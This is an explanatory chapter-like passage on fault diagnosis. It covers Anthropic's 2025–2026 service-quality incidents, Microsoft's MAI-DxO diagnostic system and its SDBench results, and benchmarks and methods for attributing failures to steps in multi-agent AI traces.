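The overlap made the search much harder. The faults produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different sets of servers, so the bad answers had no single part in common. The overlap would also have made Ochiai's formula less effective, because failures from two of the faults would have lowered the score of the part responsible for the third. Most answers also lacked the clear pass or fail label that the formula needs.

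The complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the rise with that day's routine change to the servers. An early public notice from Anthropic, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a software update that the company had since undone. Willison also reports that the company described two further bugs on 9 September. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected versions on 12 September and marked the incident resolved on 17 September.

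The corrupted output was the clearest evidence of a fault, because Thai characters in an English answer are plainly wrong. Engineers traced it to a recent change, which they undid. They fixed the routing fault by correcting the rules that match requests to servers. Anthropic says that users' specific examples, and patterns across different uses, helped isolate the faults.

The compiler bug was the hardest to isolate. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. They eventually wrote a short piece of code that gave wrong results on a TPU but correct results on an ordinary processor, which pointed to the TPU software. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

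Engineers could fix these faults without retraining the models. Routing rules, settings and compilers have specified behaviour, and engineers can replace them or compare them with a working version. They can therefore use ordinary methods to diagnose some failures of an AI service that look to users as though the model itself has become worse.

### A similar search in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products, which the company had reversed or corrected by 20 April. As before, the changes affected different users at different times, and the company's tests did not at first reproduce the problems.

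One change lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before answering. Anthropic made it to shorten waiting times, but many users preferred the slower, better answers. Every part worked as intended, so a search for a faulty component would have found nothing.

Another change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again at every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it had taken earlier steps. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff, and finding the cause took more than a week. When the engineers later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code to review, it found the bug, but the previous version, Opus 4.6, did not.

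The remaining fault was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the product gives the model. Anthropic had added a line telling Claude to keep its messages short, and weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. On one test, the new line had lowered performance by 3%, so they removed it.

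## MAI-DxO: a language-model system that diagnoses patients

MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, uses a language model to question a patient, order tests and name the disease. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), described the first version. The journal *Science* published a further study on 22 October 2026.

### A case revealed piece by piece

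The main test is Microsoft's benchmark SDBench, which uses difficult cases from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series that INTERNIST-1's developers used in 1982. Most earlier evaluations of language models supplied the whole case at once, so somebody else had already decided what to ask and which medical tests to run. SDBench leaves those decisions to the diagnostician.

Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, the patient is a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil. Antimicrobial drugs have not helped her. The diagnostician, a physician or a program, can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

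A second language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and answers the diagnostician's questions. It gives a test result only if the diagnostician orders that test by name, and it refuses vague requests. Many sensible questions have no answer in the published case. At first the Gatekeeper replied that the information was not available, but this revealed what the real physicians had not investigated. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a plausible result that fits the rest of the case.

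Each visit costs $300, however many questions the diagnostician asks before ordering a test. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system. A third model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient's care would be largely the same.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but found none that revealed the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge on five, usually because it had graded too strictly.

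### Five roles for one language model

MAI-DxO instructs one language model to act as a panel of five doctors:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases.
- **Dr. Challenger** argues against the favourite and proposes tests that could refute it.
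- **Dr. Stewardship** looks for cheaper ways to get the same information.
- **Dr. Checklist** checks that the tests have valid names and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees on its next step. It commits to a diagnosis when its certainty passes a threshold.

Nori and colleagues describe a consultation about a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling, whose scans showed thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and main blood vessels. After three rounds of questions, the panel ranked IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, first. It ranked Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, second, and lymphoma third. The panel then ordered a cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4. When the level came back normal, the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first and IgG4-related disease to third. It then ordered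 a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones, and both results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease.

The Gatekeeper had invented the antibody level, the biopsy result and the X-ray findings. The biopsy matched the cell pattern that the panel had just listed as proof of the disease. A real biopsy might have been less clear or missed the affected tissue. Because the Gatekeeper's file includes the correct diagnosis, its invented results can make the evidence clearer than it would be in a hospital, even when they don't reveal the answer directly.

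### Information for money

GDE, the program that diagnosed the arithmetic circuit, chose the measurement with the lowest expected entropy and treated all measurements as equally costly. Dr. Test-Chooser and Dr. Stewardship together have a similar task, but with prices. Nori and colleagues describe the aim as reducing uncertainty as much as possible per dollar. As a formula, that would be:

value of a test = (entropy now − expected entropy after the test) / price

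Suppose two diseases are equally likely, so the entropy is 1. A $50 blood test that picks the right one 90% of the time would lower the expected entropy to 0.47. A $2,000 biopsy that is always right would lower it to 0. The blood test removes about half the uncertainty but gives 21 times as much information per dollar, so it ranks first under the formula. The formula leaves out the harm of a wrong diagnosis or a delay, which may justify going straight to the biopsy.

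In one of the preprint's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, used alone, raised antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

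GDE also takes one measurement at a time, so each choice can use the previous result. MAI-DxO normally orders tests in batches, because patients would rather not return for each test. When Nori and colleagues made it order tests one at a time, its accuracy on 56 cases stayed at 83.9% and the average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

### Probabilities that nobody wrote down

MAI-DxO relies on a language model's medical knowledge instead of calculating entropy. The model learned this knowledge from text, so nobody has to write it down again. It can also suggest a disease that no programmer listed, which MYCIN could not do. GDE, by contrast, needed a description of the circuit and a failure rate for each part, and QMR-DT needed a probability for every link between a disease and a finding. Eric Horvitz, one of MAI-DxO's developers, worked on a similar probabilistic system, Pathfinder, in the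 1980s. Nori and colleagues say that such systems did not spread widely partly because experts had to supply so many detailed probabilities.

The disadvantage is that MAI-DxO has no table of probabilities to inspect. In QMR-DT, an engineer could find a wrong probability and correct it. In the printed consultation, MAI-DxO's panel ranks the three diseases without giving numbers. Whether IgG4-related disease should have fallen to third place depends on how often patients with that disease have a normal antibody level. Suppose the panel started with probabilities of 50% for IgG4-related disease, 30% for Erdheim-Chester disease and 20% for lymphoma, and that 95% of patients with either of the other two diseases have a normal level. If 30% of patients with IgG4-related disease also have a normal level, Bayes' rule lowers its probability to 24% and puts it third, as the panel did. If 50% do, its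 probability falls to 34%, which puts it second.

The model generates the panel's discussion as text, and the reasons in it may not be the ones that produced the choice. By contrast, when a physician typed WHY, MYCIN displayed the actual rule it was trying to apply. Nori and colleagues read cases in which MAI-DxO and o3 disagreed, and credit the Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger roles with keeping the panel from sticking with its first idea. Removing one role at a time and rerunning the cases would test that explanation more directly.

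The five doctors are also less independent than the doctors on a real panel. The same model plays all five, so if it has never learnt about a disease, Dr. Challenger is unlikely to raise it. The camera and lidar detectors that both missed the deer had a similar weakness.

### From the preprint to the study in *Science*

For the preprint, 21 physicians in the United States and Britain worked on the 56 most recent of the 304 cases. All were generalists: 17 worked in primary care and four in hospitals. They had a median of 12 years' experience and were not allowed to look anything up. The programs worked on all 304 cases:

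| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The last four rows all use o3. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore came from the model, which was right in 78.6% of cases by itself. The panel mainly lowered the cost. The different sets of cases do not explain the gap, because the programs tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set.

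The 2026 study changed the comparison by letting physicians use references, adding a second set of cases and testing newer models. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it correctly diagnosed 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians.

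The complex set again had 304 cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians without textbooks or online references scored 22%, close to the preprint's figure, so access to references raised their accuracy by more than half. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81%, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of American emergency-department records.

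The study also compared several language models with and without the panel. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, gives these figures for the complex cases:

| Language model | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% |

With GPT-5, the panel cut the cost of about $8,400 a case by roughly $3,000. The newer GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 when each worked alone, but GPT-5.5 with the panel did better than GPT-5 alone. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference with either model. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at a similar cost. The panel's five roles seem to help when a case is long and misleading, or when the model is weak. For ordinary emergencies, a short instruction to a strong model did just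 as well.

### Hard cases and ordinary patients

Physicians' low scores on the complex cases are unsurprising, because the journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive, and a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The test of INTERNIST-1 included expert discussants, but Microsoft compared MAI-DxO only with generalists working alone. MAI-DxO outperformed them, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would outperform a hospital's specialists and teams.

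In the preprint, the physicians also worked quickly and by text chat, averaging 11.8 minutes a case and completing about 36 cases each. In ordinary practice, a physician can examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait a week to see what develops.

Nobody in the complex set is healthy or has a harmless complaint. A program that always flags a rare disease would not score any worse for it on such a test, but in a clinic it would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, which can easily outnumber correct diagnoses when a disease is rare. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday practice, and on those the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians was 33 points instead of 47.

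Scores also depend on which rare diseases a test includes. *DxDirector* describes a smaller language model that also works through a case step by step. On a collection of 22,901 cases covering 4,597 rare diseases, it diagnosed 36% correctly, and o3-mini, the best commercial model in the comparison, diagnosed 33%. Both models are much weaker than GPT-5.5, but their low scores are a reason not to treat 83% as the accuracy on rare diseases in general.

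The published cases may also have been in a model's training data. The preprint's 56 recent cases guarded against this because most were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did as well on them as on the others. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, later than any of those cases, so its training data may include them.

The price list only roughly reflects the burden of tests on a patient. It leaves out pain, risk and waiting time, and a cheap test can be the wrong choice if the patient is deteriorating. The evaluation also ends when the diagnostician names a disease, so MAI-DxO doesn't treat anyone or see whether a treatment works. When a first diagnosis is wrong, physicians often find out from the patient's response to treatment.

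### Trials with real patients

Researchers have started to test language models on real patients, but not yet MAI-DxO. M3 Global Research reports that in April 2026 *Science* published a study that tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, on the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians did so in 55%, a difference of about nine patients.

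Smithsonian Magazine notes that the model worked from written documentation alone. Hospital staff had therefore already questioned the patients and decided what to record, which is much of the work that SDBench tests. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. His colleague Arjun Manrai says nobody involved thinks the findings support replacing doctors.

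Google has gone further by letting its system, AMIE, talk to patients. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AMIE asked patients about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with their own clinician, while a physician supervised in real time. The trial mainly tested safety, measured partly by how often the supervisor had to interrupt. It had no comparison group, so it could not show whether AMIE improved patients' diagnoses.

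Physicians would probably use such a system as a second opinion, so their accuracy with its help matters more than its accuracy alone. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) examines how four general-purpose models affect physicians' accuracy on 40 rare-disease cases. Each model received a complete case description in a single query, so the study did not test whether the models can help physicians choose which questions to ask or which tests to order.

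Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel Deaconess but had not announced a start date as of October. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also consult MAI-DxO, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the physicians'. This protects patients from the program's mistakes, but it also means the study can't show whether following the program's advice would make them healthier. A randomised trial could show this if it compared the health of patients treated with and without the AI's involvement. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health.

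## Teams of AI agents: finding the step that caused a failure

MAI-DxO's panel is one language model playing five doctors. Other systems divide a task among several AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as searching the web or running code. One agent may plan the work, another may look up information, and a third may check the result. When the team gives a wrong answer, the mistake that caused it may have happened many steps earlier.

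*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings both placed in their top ten. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a ranking table. At step 16, another agent, Assistant, compared the two lists. It left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of them, and instead counted the film just below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*. At step 19, the team answered five, but the correct answer was six.

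The fault occurred at step 16, but the failure became visible at step 19. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agents' messages, actions and results. It is a form of isolation in which the component is a single step.

Faults are harder to locate in an agent's trace than in a circuit. An agent can word a correct message in many ways, so its messages can't be checked against a single correct output as a multiplier's results can. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the system, so developers may not know whether a failure reflects a defect or chance. The trace of a long task can also exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the failure.

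### The Who&When benchmark

In 2025, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. According to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), 126 of these are "algorithm-generated" traces, which come from teams that a program assembled for each task and average 8.7 steps. The other 58 are "hand-crafted" traces, which come from a team that people designed and average 51.6 steps.

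Experts labelled each trace with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure, and reached a consensus over several rounds. They judged from the record whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure, without rerunning the team with that step corrected.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a language model to act as the judge:

- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole trace and names the agent and the step.
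- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive.
- **Binary search:** the judge chooses the half of the trace that contains the error, then halves that part, and so on.

The early results were poor. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, list these shares of correctly identified steps, for judges that did not know the right answer to the task:

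| Method | Hand-crafted traces | Algorithm-generated traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 6.9% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 6.9% | 16.6% |

On the shorter traces, all three did worse than choosing at random. The judges were much better at naming the agent. With the all-at-once prompt, they named the right one in 48% of the hand-crafted traces and 60% of the others. An agent usually acts several times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent and the wrong step.

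A judge can easily go wrong in a binary search because it never returns to a half of the trace that it has discarded, so a single wrong choice makes it miss the faulty step. A trace of 52 steps takes about six halvings. If the judge picks the correct half 80% of the time, it gets all six right in only 26% of traces.

### Scores in late 2026

The highest score on the full benchmark in the autumn of 2026 was 52.7%, from Deng and colleagues' program, DeFA. They reran the older methods with the same language model, GLM-5.2:

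| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |
| AgentRx | 59.8% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |

DeFA finds the exact step almost three times as often as the all-at-once prompt, but the two methods score nearly the same when any answer within three steps of the correct one counts. DeFA would therefore be less useful to an engineer who is going to read the surrounding messages anyway than to a program that automatically rewrites the identified step and so needs the exact one.

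Simple prompts also work better with stronger models. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with an ordinary prompt found the right step in 52.4% of algorithm-generated traces and 35.7% of hand-crafted ones, or 43 of 91 traces (47%) overall. Luo and colleagues' method, CoLFA, reached 46.7% on all 184 traces with a different model. The test sets differ, but much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models rather than better methods.

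Long traces remain difficult to diagnose. Luo and colleagues also tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a collection of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. CoLFA was the most accurate of the nine methods they compared, but its best score was 23.6%. It came within five steps of the one that caused the failure in 36.2% of the traces.

### Two meanings of "decisive"

Who&When defines the decisive step by what would happen if someone corrected it:

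decisive step = the earliest erroneous step i such that correcting step i would turn the failure into a success

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently for its benchmark, TraceElephant, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If an agent makes a mistake that a later agent is responsible for catching, the run is still recoverable until the later agent misses it.

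Different agents can be at fault under the two definitions. Suppose a team has to work out what 12 off-peak train tickets cost. The correct fare is £30 per ticket, so the answer should be £360.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the off-peak fare |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the railway's price list |
| 3 | Researcher | Reports the peak fare, £40 |
| 4 | Planner | Passes the fare to the calculator |
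| 5 | Calculator | Works out 12 × £40 = £480 |
| 6 | Planner | Asks the checker to compare the fare with the price list |
| 7 | Checker | Opens the price list |
| 8 | Checker | Approves the £40 fare |
| 9 | Writer | Drafts an answer of £480 |
| 10 | Planner | Submits £480 |

Correcting step 3 would have led to the right answer. Correcting step 8 would have too, because a checker who rejected the fare would have sent the team back to the price list. Under Who&When's definition, the decisive step is the earlier of the two, the researcher's error at step 3. Under TraceElephant's definition, it is step 8, because checking the fare was the checker's job and so failure was not inevitable until the checker approved it. If the team had no checker, the decisive step would be step 3 under both definitions.

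Both choices are valid. An engineer can work on the researcher to reduce the number of misread tables, or on the checker to keep misread tables from doing harm. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error allows for either. But a judge that uses one definition will score lower on a benchmark that uses the other.

People also disagree when they use the same definition. Before discussing their labels, TraceElephant's expert annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on at which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A judge that disagrees with the final label may therefore have chosen a step that some of the annotators would have accepted.

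### What a fuller record adds

Who&When's traces contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. In the ticket example, the trace might not show the price list, so a reader could not tell whether the researcher misread the list or copied an error from it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these traces.

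The TraceElephant dataset records every agent's inputs, instructions and tool results, and the system's design. It contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems, including SWE-Agent, which repairs software. SWE-Agent is a single agent, so its "responsible agent" is one of its functions, such as planning or using tools.

Chen and colleagues tested a judge that could search this record. With the full record, it identified the agent responsible in 66% of cases and the step that caused the failure in 30%. Without the inputs and the information about the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The comparison is convincing because the failures, the judge and the labels stayed the same. Removing only the inputs lowered the step score to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the drop in that score.

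Letting the judge restart the system at a suspected step and test the effect of a change raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3%, or by about seven traces.

Access to a working system also helps determine whether the agent was at fault at all, since a software task may have a broken test that no agent could pass. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that can execute code and run tests to distinguish agent failures from faulty tasks. On the same kind of scale as above, its best version agreed with human labels at 0.833, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.929. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task, and not all models benefited from being able to run the code.

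### Comparing runs and checking rules

FAMAS, a method by Yu Ge and colleagues, adapts spectrum-based fault localisation from ordinary software. It runs the same task repeatedly and looks for actions that are common in failed runs and rare in successful ones, much as Ochiai's formula scores program statements.

Suppose the ticket team attempts its task ten times and fails six times. In all six failures, the researcher mistakenly reports the peak fare and the checker approves it. The researcher makes the same mistake in one of the successful runs, but the checker catches it. The comparison therefore ranks the checker's approval (step 8) above the researcher's misreading (step 3), because the approval occurs only in failures. Under Who&When's definition, the cause would be step 3.

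The method needs the correct answer, or some other way to sort the runs into successes and failures. Liao and colleagues left FAMAS out of their comparison for this reason, and they note the high cost of repeated runs. Because agents rarely write the same message twice, a program also has to work out which actions in different runs count as the same.

AgentRx, by Barke and colleagues, needs only the failed run. It checks each step against constraints that follow from the task and the tools. In the ticket example, one constraint would be that the fare must be off-peak. AgentRx then gives the violations to a judge as evidence. This resembles runtime verification, except that the rules concern an agent's work.

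One mistake can produce several constraint violations. The peak fare breaks the rule at step 3 and again wherever a later agent uses it, so the judge still has to identify which violation marks the step that caused the failure. In Deng and colleagues' tests with three language models, AgentRx found the decisive step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When traces, compared with 15% to 18% for the all-at-once prompt.

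### Following an error through the team

Several methods try to separate the origin of an error from its later repetitions by drawing a graph of how information passed between steps. Liao and colleagues' program, EMFA, works backwards from the wrong answer:

1. It finds the step at which the failure became visible.
2. It links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, and traces these links back from the failure.
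3. It moves forward again along the links and marks where an error entered, spread or disappeared.
4. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat the same work without making progress.
5. It selects up to four suspicious steps and asks a language model whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure.

With GPT-4o, EMFA found the decisive step in 32.8% of hand-crafted traces and 50.0% of the others. Removing the search for loops made little difference on the hand-crafted traces but lowered the score on the others to 33.3%. Removing error tracing lowered the scores to 1.7% and 13.5%, respectively.

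DeFA builds a similar graph. In the film example, it links steps 12, 16 and 19. It then compares the table retrieved at step 12 with how Assistant used it at step 16, and finds that the table was correct but Assistant misread it.

A link between two steps alone does not show which one is at fault, because an agent can misuse correct information or repeat an earlier error. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly calculated that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team repeated the error in its answer.

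Guo and colleagues' program, BLADE, therefore examines selected handoffs and classifies how the receiving agent used its source. The agent may have used the source faithfully, misread it, treated a guess as a fact, passed on an old error or repaired one. The final judge receives these findings as evidence, but can overrule them and choose any step as the cause of the failure. They cite Reiter's theory of diagnosis as an inspiration.

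On the 58 hand-crafted Who&When traces, the judge scored 24.1% (14 traces) with no such evidence, 27.6% (16) with the links alone and 31.0% (18) with the findings as well. This is too small a sample to prove much. Across all 1,228 failures in the study, with the five sets of traces weighted equally, BLADE scored 5.6 percentage points higher than the all-at-once prompt (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6).

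Results for such programs do not always hold with new models. CHIEF, an earlier method based on causal graphs, had a published score of 29.3% on the hand-crafted traces. When Luo and colleagues reran it with two newer models, it scored 13.8% and 10.3%. EMFA's score on the algorithm-generated traces fell from 50% to about 40% when Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with any of three other models.

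More analysis does not guarantee a better answer. CoLFA selects the steps that lead to the final result, replaces repeated text with references, and queries the judge once. It was more accurate than CHIEF and used about 7,100 tokens per trace, compared with CHIEF's 69,300. BLADE did as well or better on three sets of traces when it examined only 13% to 23% of the possible handoffs.

### Reading the judge's activations

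Zheng and colleagues asked whether a judge that names the wrong step nevertheless has the information to name the right one. As a language model processes text, it represents each part as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the step, and w and b are weights learned from labelled traces. The probe picks the step with the highest score.

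In tests on seven small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probes found the decisive step in 37% to 48% of the algorithm-generated traces. The same models' own answers were right for 11% to 24% of these traces, even with the best of three prompts for each model.

In a second experiment, the researchers identified parts of each model that tended to focus on the decisive step, then fed the step those parts focused on into the parts that produce the answer. The models' accuracy rose to between 22% and 38%. This is stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that changing how a model uses its own activations changes its answers.

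But the probe had an advantage over the prompts because it had learnt from labelled traces in the same benchmark. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that ranks steps only by the words and short strings of characters they contain. It picked the right step in 37.5% of the 126 algorithm-generated traces, about as often as the weakest probes. Some of the probes' lead may therefore come from learning what a labelled step in this benchmark usually looks like.

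### Kinds of failure

After finding the step that caused a failure, an engineer still has to work out what kind of mistake occurred there. The best-known classification, MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of results. In the ticket example, the checker's approval at step 8 would belong to the last group.

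Such a classification helps developers see which problems recur, but it cannot by itself explain why a run failed. According to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026), MAST's creators drew the 14 types from 150 traces and reported that inadequate checking is also common in successful runs. For example, if the ticket checker never compares anything with the price list, its checks are inadequate even in runs where the researcher reads the fare correctly.

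### Reading a trace and changing it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp extend this point to all methods that only read a finished trace. A judge can see that a mistake preceded a failure, but not whether the run would have succeeded without it. To find out, someone has to restore the system to the moment of the mistake, change one thing and let it continue.

The objection applies even to methods described as "counterfactual". Who&When defines the decisive step by the effect of correcting it, but its experts only estimated that effect. A judge that matches their labels therefore matches their opinion, which may differ from what would have happened. The last stage of EMFA also relies on an estimate, because a language model predicts the effect of a repair without carrying it out.

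Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two language-model raters to classify 41 papers on agents' failures. One rater identified only one paper whose method restored a working state partway through a run and let the same agent continue, while the other identified three.

Reading is still useful because it takes little work and narrows hundreds of steps down to a few. In the film example, comparing two lists is enough to show that Assistant made an error, but not whether that error alone accounts for the failure. If Assistant would have miscounted the films anyway, correcting the list would not have prevented the failure.

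### Failures made on purpose

Researchers can get reliable labels by causing the failures themselves. Guibin Zhang and colleagues built a training set this way in *AgenTracer*. They corrected steps in failed runs and replayed the runs to find the decisive step, and they inserted errors into other runs. They used the data to train an 8-billion-parameter model to attribute failures. On Who&When, it beat much larger general models of 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. Liao and colleagues list its step scores as 20.7% on hand-crafted traces and 37.3% on algorithm-generated ones. GPT-5.6 Terra has since exceeded these scores with an ordinary prompt.

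*Who&When Pro*, which Jiale Liu and colleagues published in 2026, applies stricter controls. They start with a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step and insert one error there. If the run then fails, they label that step as the cause. This produced 12,326 labelled failures from 26 benchmarks. Exact replay matters because agents that start again from the beginning may act differently before they reach the inserted error, so the run could fail for another reason.

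A run can also fail after the inserted error for an unrelated reason. For example, a team might fail in 20% of its runs from a given point even without the error. Repeating the run from that point without the error would show how often this happens.

Inserted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. On 300 text traces from Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of cases with GLM-5.2, and the all-at-once prompt did so in 69.7%. AgentRx scored 68.0%, so its constraint checks gave no advantage here. DeFA named the kind of error correctly in only 41% of cases.

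The gap is clearest in the results of Duan and colleagues' ranking program, which found 90.9% of the inserted errors in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in TraceElephant's natural failures, even though it had trained on examples of both. Part of the reason is that TraceElephant's traces are longer, with about 27 records each compared with about 6 in Who&When Pro, so even a random choice is less likely to be right.

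The program may also have learnt what inserted errors look like. It still found 86.8% of them after the researchers hid the words that carried the content. When they tested it on agent systems that were not in its training data, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

Guo and colleagues found a more direct clue to the inserted errors in Who&When Pro. One of its systems, Magentic-One, keeps a log of its lead agent's instructions. In 636 of 811 runs, exactly one message differed from its entry in the log, and this was the inserted error. Records from two other systems explicitly marked which turns were inserted or replayed. Guo and colleagues removed this information before testing BLADE, but a judge with access to it could score well without diagnosing anything.

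### When a restored run is not the same run

Replaying or restoring a run is harder than it seems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in November 2026 with simulated tasks in which tools sometimes fail at random. They saved the system's state at 24 points and later restored it. A fixed program chose the next actions, so no language model could add variation. Each restored state matched the original on the usual check, which compares digital fingerprints of the saved data.

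The restored run nevertheless diverged from the live one in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and in 20 of the 24 when it was 20%.

The cause was the random numbers that determined when a tool failed. A computer normally takes such numbers from a long sequence fixed by a starting value, called the seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence when it was saved, but the saved data did not include its position in the sequence, so the restored run started again from the beginning. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, all 24 runs matched at both failure rates.

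The common safeguard of comparing copies restored from the same save would have missed the problem. Five such copies agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the start, revealed the difference.

The experiment does not show that existing attributions are wrong. The final grade was the same in every case, because the fixed program retried failed tools until they worked. A language model might respond to a failed tool by changing its plan, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

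### Repeating the test

Exact replay may be impossible with a commercial language model, because the provider's servers can return different answers to the same request. Researchers can instead continue the run many times with the change and many times without it, and compare the success rates. They can apply the same method to a single model's reasoning by resampling its transcript.

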